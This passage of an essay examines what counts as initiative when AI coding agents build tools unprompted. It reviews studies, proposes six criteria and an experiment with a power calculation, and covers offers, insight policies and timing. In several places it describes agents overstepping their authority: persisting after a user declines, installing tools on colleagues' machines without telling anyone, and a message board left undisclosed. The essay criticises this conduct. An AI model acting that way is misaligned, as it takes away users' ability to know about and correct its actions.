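*EigenBench* (2025), a comparative measure of models' values, combined five models with five personas, such as "utilitarian" and "corporate". The persona explained 79% of the variation in the resulting scores, and the model explained the other 21%. *EigenBench* reasonably interprets the 21% as evidence of dispositions that persist across prompts, but a short description of a persona explained almost four times as much of the variation as the choice of model.

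*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) examined traits in open-weight models using persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits. Nine traits relevant to agents, including "resourceful", "autonomous" and "curious", were present by default, and steering with the vectors could strengthen them only a little. This suggests that models have stable dispositions, but it is weak evidence about whether they build general-purpose tools. If models are already about as resourceful as steering can make them, then a model can evidently be resourceful in this sense and still write one-off scripts.

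*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), which covers dozens of models and uses both questionnaires and tasks, attributes these profiles largely to how they are measured. A model's description of itself as proactive is therefore poor evidence that it will build tools without being asked.

It may make sense to say that one model builds more tools than another, even if neither has a fixed rate. Kozachek and Srivastava tested ten models in workplace folders and in an empty sandbox. Ranked by how often they produced something, the models came in a similar order in both settings, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order. But a model's rate differed by up to 22 percentage points between the two settings, and rates also changed with the wording of the prompt.

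A stable disposition to build tools would not be enough for initiative, because initiative requires judging when a tool would be useful. An agent that writes a parser for every log, including logs that nobody will read again, shows poor judgement even though it behaves consistently.

### Initiative as conduct

The third position is that initiative is a way of behaving, so an observer can identify it without knowing what goes on inside the agent. The best-developed account comes from research on work, where Frese and Fay (2001), in *Personal Initiative*, define personal initiative as behaviour that is self-starting, proactive and persistent.

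One of their examples closely resembles tool-building. A secretary in a university department books travel through an agency that has agreed to give the university discounts. She finds the service poor, compares other agencies and negotiates a better deal. She is self-starting because nobody told her to do this and her job didn't require it. She is proactive because she expects to book more trips and prepares for them. She would need persistence if the first agencies refused or her colleagues resisted the change.

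"Self-starting" is hard to define for people whose job is to take the initiative, such as chief executives. Frese and Fay call an act self-starting if it is at a large "psychological distance" from the normal or obvious course. A manager who adopts an idea that every trade magazine is discussing has not gone far from the obvious course, but the same idea may be a real departure in another country or industry.

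An agent asked about a failed import would normally search the log. Writing a parser for every log in the project goes well beyond that. But if the project has a guidance file that tells agents to keep a script for each type of log, writing the parser is the obvious thing to do and shows little initiative. On this account, initiative is always relative to what others would normally do in the same situation, so the causal argument does not rule it out.

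Frese and Fay also give evidence for studying what people do instead of their traits. They measured initiative through interviews about what people had done and through a personality questionnaire, and the two measures correlated only weakly (0.11 to 0.29). In a study that followed workers over time, behaviour before unemployment predicted whether people found another job, but the questionnaire did not.

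After German reunification, western managers complained that eastern employees lacked initiative, much like the complaint about coding agents. This prompted research by Frese and colleagues, who found that initiative was indeed lower in the east, partly because eastern jobs gave people less control and less complex work. If agents rarely build tools, the reason may similarly lie partly in the jobs they have been given, such as isolated tasks in folders that a scaffold deletes afterwards.

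Other accounts of agency leave out anticipation, which matters most for building tools. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes three dimensions of agency: preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. An agent could score high on the last two by following a long set of instructions exactly, without anticipating anything.

The workplace account needs some changes to fit software. Frese and Fay describe people with high initiative as somewhat rebellious and count persistence against a reluctant supervisor as part of initiative. That may be healthy in an office, but an agent that keeps installing its parser after the user has declined it is a nuisance or worse. For a coding agent, persistence should mean something narrower, such as repairing the parser when it fails on a second log.

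### Six criteria for a tool

If initiative is a matter of behavior, we can judge it by what an agent builds, when, and what happens to the tool afterwards. Each criterion below excludes a case it would be misleading to call initiative.

**The agent must not be cued to make the tool.** Live-SWE-agent's program for reading library records fails this criterion because the scaffold repeatedly prompted the agent to consider whether a tool would help. The agent deserves credit for choosing a good tool, but not for deciding to make one. Vague encouragement weakens a claim of initiative less. As Frese and Fay say of executives, an instruction to take the initiative is so abstract that it leaves nearly every decision open.

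**The agent finds the need itself.** Suppose the user writes, "This import fails every Monday, and someone loses an hour each time." The user has not mentioned tools but has already noticed the recurring need, which is arguably the hard part. An agent that found six similar repairs in the repository's history would have noticed the need itself. The leap-year checker that an idle agent wrote fails for a different reason, which is that it met no need because nobody had any dates to check.

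**Genuine initiative should have benefits beyond the current task.** GPT-5.6 Sol's email script was sensible, but it saved effort on only one expense claim, so ordinary efficiency explains it. Frese and Fay similarly treat offering to help a colleague who is behind schedule as initiative, but consider showing the colleague how to avoid falling behind again a higher form of it.

**Genuine initiative includes restraint when a tool isn't worth building.** An agent that builds a parser for every log will sometimes build a useful one by luck. We can exclude this agent by checking whether it also builds a parser for the log of a data migration that will never run again. A single good parser can't show restraint, so this criterion applies to an agent's behaviour over many tasks. Those tasks must include some where the agent does build a tool, because an agent that never builds anything gets no credit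 for not building a parser for the migration log.

One criterion is whether the tool gets used later. If an agent saves a general parser in a temporary folder without mentioning it, and another session writes a new one the next week, the first agent's work benefited nobody. This criterion depends partly on luck, since the import might never fail again. It seems fair to apply it only when a suitable task comes up, and otherwise to check whether the agent left the parser and a usage note where a later session would find them.

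**The agent must act within its authority and tell the user what it did.** An agent could meet all the other criteria while installing its parser on every colleague's machine without telling anyone. Frese and Fay acknowledge that initiative always risks exceeding what management wants. They cite an airline employee who went to great lengths to get a customer to their destination, at considerable cost to the company.

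*Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) applies research on such limits to AI agents, using an "inverted doughnut" from organisational psychology. The centre contains prescribed duties, where deviation is discouraged because mistakes threaten safety or coordination. The ring around it is a zone of discretion, where mistakes remain correctable and initiative is welcome. Anything beyond the outer edge is overreach. For our agent, the centre might be the import itself, which the agent should not alter while diagnosing it. A parser on a separate branch would fall in the zone of discretion, because the user can delete it. Installing a new command on everyone's machine would be overreach.

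Disclosure belongs in the same criterion because users can't correct or remove something they don't know about. The message board does not meet the disclosure requirement, however useful it was to the agents. Prompts may also need to state the limits, since agents in one pilot overreached less when told what the user had authorised.

### Should an offer count as much as a tool?

An agent could also tell the user, "This import has failed six times since March. I can turn today's script into a parser for all of these logs." The agent hasn't built anything yet, but it has found a recurring need and left the decision to the user.

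Frese and Fay would count suggestions and warnings as initiative. Assembly-line workers usually may not change the process, but they can still suggest an improvement or warn colleagues that a drill could damage the cables beneath. *Proactive Agent* (2024), an early attempt to train language models to take the initiative, likewise defines a proactive agent as one that proposes tasks without being asked.

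An offer is often the better choice as well. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out when software should act, ask, or do nothing. His example was LookOut, a program that read incoming emails and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

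Let *p* be the probability that the user wants a service. The expected utility of providing it is

*p* × (utility if wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (utility if unwanted)

and the same formula applies to asking and to doing nothing. The best option is the one with the highest result. Here are some illustrative utilities for the parser, on Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1.

| Option | User wants a parser | User doesn't want one |
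|---|---|---|
| Build it | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Offer it | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

With these numbers, the agent should do nothing if *p* is below about 29%, build the parser if *p* is above about 86%, and offer to build it in between. An unwanted parser does less harm if the agent can save it in a scratch folder where it bothers nobody. Raising the utility of building an unwanted parser from 0.2 to 0.7 lowers the threshold for building to 50%. Interruptions are more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so the agent should then require a higher *p* before offering.

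Horvitz also recommends "doing less", but doing it correctly, when the user's goal is uncertain. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the relevant week. A coding agent could similarly answer the question with a short script that takes the file path as an argument, and mention that the script would be easy to extend.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026) distinguishes three depths of intervention: preparing material without presenting it, suggesting it for review, and acting without further confirmation. In a study with 30 participants, trust fell sharply after a single intervention at the wrong depth, even when the work was correct, and it did not necessarily recover when the agent returned to the preferred depth. The study was small and used scenarios, but it suggests that one unwelcome parser could make a user reject a later one that would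 have been useful.

When we judge initiative, an offer to build a tool should count as much as a finished tool, but it needs to meet comparable criteria. Otherwise an agent could score well by ending every answer with "Would you like me to build a tool for this?" To count, an offer should name a recurring need and the evidence for it, and the agent should not make offers when a tool wouldn't be worth building. Researchers should still report offers and tools separately, because an offer doesn't show that the agent can build a working tool or that a later session will use it.

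### Google's insight policy

*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026), a proposal from Google Labs, also addresses the decision to offer, ask or stay silent. People often confuse autonomy, the ability to act without supervision, with proactivity, which is deciding whether and when to act without an explicit prompt. Bui and Evangelopoulos separate the two and argue that researchers should judge proactive coding agents by their insight policy.

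Bui and Evangelopoulos define an insight as a well-supported and timely hypothesis about what matters next for the developer, paired with one of four actions: notify, question, draft or stay silent. The insight policy selects the action and the evidence, writes any message, and adapts after feedback. An insight must meet four tests. Its benefit must justify interrupting the developer now, a reviewer must be able to trace its evidence, the action must suit the situation, and the developer's response must be able to change later decisions.

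Suppose a payment provider announces that it will retire an old interface in two weeks. The agent should stay silent while the only sign is a release note and the developer is busy with an unrelated incident. It should notify the developer once the current work touches the checkout code, warnings appear in the automated tests, and colleagues confirm that they plan to migrate this week. If the developer then asks the agent to handle routine migration work, it may draft a change. Similarly, if an import keeps failing, the agent could stay silent after the first failure and offer a parser after the fourth.

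Bui and Evangelopoulos sort agents into three levels. Reactive agents run when a developer prompts them, and scheduled agents run at set times or after predefined events. Situation-aware agents monitor events continuously, weigh the benefit of stepping in against the disruption, and learn from each developer's responses. The researchers reviewed the public documentation of five deployed coding products and found none that described a meaningful calculation of how disruptive an interruption would be or treated staying silent as an explicit action. The products may have undocumented features, but commercial agents seem to have gained more ways to start work than ways to decide whether to start it.

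#### The test on 705 bugs

The paper presents no measured results. Google's blog post about the paper reports results from a preliminary benchmark, built from 705 bugs and 1,178 code changes in Google's internal code. The researchers grouped similar bugs that engineers had filed and fixed at about the same time. For example, sandbox timeouts, configuration failures and unreliable network tests might all relate to one goal, such as making the sandbox more reliable. The agent then had to explore the code and identify what needed attention.

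With one round of exploration, the agent found a highly relevant insight, scoring 4.5 out of 5 on average. For complex problems, a correct insight appeared among the agent's top five in 33% of cases with two rounds of exploration and 57% with three (a measure called Hit@5).

The post's claim that this "proves" the value of extra rounds is too strong. Each goal combines several bugs, so the test covers far fewer cases than 705. The two percentages could come from a sample as small as 21, with 7 correct after two rounds and 12 after three. It is still plausible that extra rounds help, and this matters for tool building because an agent that stops investigating once it can answer the question may never see the older failures that would justify a parser.

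Hit@5 also measures only part of an insight policy. The agent gets five attempts with no penalty for wrong ones, whereas a developer would have to read all five. The agent was also told to look for insights, so the result doesn't show whether it would have started looking unasked. Because the correct answers come from problems that engineers eventually fixed, an agent that found a real problem everyone had missed would get no credit.

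The grouped bugs could still be useful for studying tool-building. Five timeouts in a month might justify writing a diagnostic program. A researcher could give an agent the fifth bug, leave the other four in the project's history, and record whether the agent proposes or builds one.

### Live workplaces and fixed folders

Kozachek and Srivastava argue that observing agents in a live workplace cannot show whether an action was self-directed, because files appear, colleagues reply and deadlines move. If an agent writes a parser just after a colleague complains about the logs, there is no way to tell from the record whether it acted on its own initiative or responded to the complaint. They add that a rich environment can produce new behaviour by itself, citing an earlier experiment in which simulated agents learned to use tools because their competitors kept improving.

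Their folders avoid this problem because only the agent could change them. If the agent writes something at turn 30, it can't be reacting to an outside event at turn 29. After the first turn, it reads only files it chose to open, so differences in behaviour must come from the model, the prompt or chance.

This is a good argument against drawing conclusions from single episodes in a live workplace, but it goes too far. A fixed folder still contains cues, since the researchers wrote the records and placed the problems in them. A response to an event can also show initiative. Frese and Fay describe an employee who hears that an American company will take over his employer and organises English lessons for his colleagues. The news prompted him, but the lessons were far from the obvious response. Likewise, if a fourth failed import prompts an agent to write a parser, we can still credit the agent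 with seeing what the failure implied.

A company could also randomly vary which agents saw the colleague's complaint to measure how much the complaint raised the rate of tool-building, although this still wouldn't explain why any particular agent built a parser.

Kozachek and Srivastava acknowledge that agents that act on events will look less active in a fixed folder. Oh and colleagues argue instead that researchers should test proactive help in changing environments, because its effects appear later. Their testbed has ten scenarios, each lasting seven to ten simulated days, with a clock, scheduled events and simulated users who react to the agent. Across 23 combinations of model and scaffold, the ability to do useful work correlated only weakly with choosing the right time (0.31) and depth (0.34) of intervention.

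The main drawback of a fixed folder for studying tool-building is that no new tasks arrive. The folder can hold logs of five failed imports, but without a sixth, nobody can see whether the agent would use a parser it wrote. A simple compromise is to keep the folder fixed during each session and add the next log in a new session, on the same schedule for every agent. The new logs then can't explain differences between conditions, and the agent still gets a chance to use its tool.

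### A test of unprompted tool-building

A test could vary the three things that previous studies have tended to mix together. The agent would have only a shell, in a repository with no helper scripts and no rule against creating files. The user would ask why last night's import failed, and the project's history would contain several similar failures.

| Factor | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
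| Tool cue | No mention of tools | "You may create any tools that would help." |
| Future tasks | No mention of later work | "You will get more failed imports this month." |
| Storage | "This folder will be deleted when you finish." | "This folder will be kept for later sessions." |

Crossing these factors gives eight conditions. The one that matters most for initiative has no tool cue, no announcement and a folder that persists. In that condition, an agent has to find the need itself, and a parser it builds can be useful later. The announcement is a separate factor from the tool cue because it tells the agent about the need without mentioning tools. Both versions of the storage factor mention the folder, so any hint this gives is present in both.

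Each task also needs a control in which building a tool takes more effort than it saves. The question and the length of the log stay the same, but the project's records show that the log came from a migration that is permanently finished. In controls with an announcement, the later tasks would be unrelated. An agent that builds parsers in 15% of the recurring tasks and 2% of the controls shows judgement about when to build, whereas one that builds them in 15% of both does not. The conditions with a deleted folder also test restraint because, by the break-even formula, later tasks can't offset the effort of building a tool that won't survive.

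To count as general-purpose, a parser would have to work on logs that the agent had not seen. Researchers would then give another log to a new session to measure whether the parser is used later. People who don't know which condition a run came from should classify the offers. Using a language model for this would be risky, since Oh and colleagues found that such judges often confuse the quality of an agent's work with whether a user would trust it.

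#### How many runs are needed

Suppose we want to distinguish a building rate of 5% from one of 15%. We accept a 5% chance of a false alarm in a two-sided test and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of runs per condition is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85)]² / (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 140

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error rates, and 0.10 is the average of the two building rates. An experiment with 50 runs per condition, like the small Live-SWE-agent experiment, would usually fail to detect a real difference of this size.

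Running eight conditions and their controls 140 times each would take 2,240 runs per model, but a smaller plan could answer the main questions. To measure the average effect of one factor, we can compare four conditions with the other four, so 35 runs in each are enough, or 560 including the controls. Another 210 would bring the most important condition and its control up to 140 each, for a total of 770. Showing that an announcement matters only when the folder persists would take more runs, about 210 in each of four combinations if the rate is 15% in one and 5% in the others.

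These runs should use a variety of logs. Thirty-five tasks with four runs each would be much more informative than 140 runs of one task, and using several wordings of the request would guard against a result that depends on a single phrase. If an agent built no general parser in 140 runs, its true rate under those conditions would probably be below about 2%.

Frese and Fay warn that experiments tend to restrict people to actions that aren't self-started. This experiment has the same limitation, since it can detect only the kinds of tool its designers anticipated. Bui and Evangelopoulos suggest studying agents during real work by running the insight policy in "shadow mode". The agent records what it would have offered without showing it to the developer, and reviewers later judge each decision using only the evidence available at the time. Using this method for tools would also reveal parsers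 that an agent considered and decided against, although asking it to record such ideas is itself a cue.
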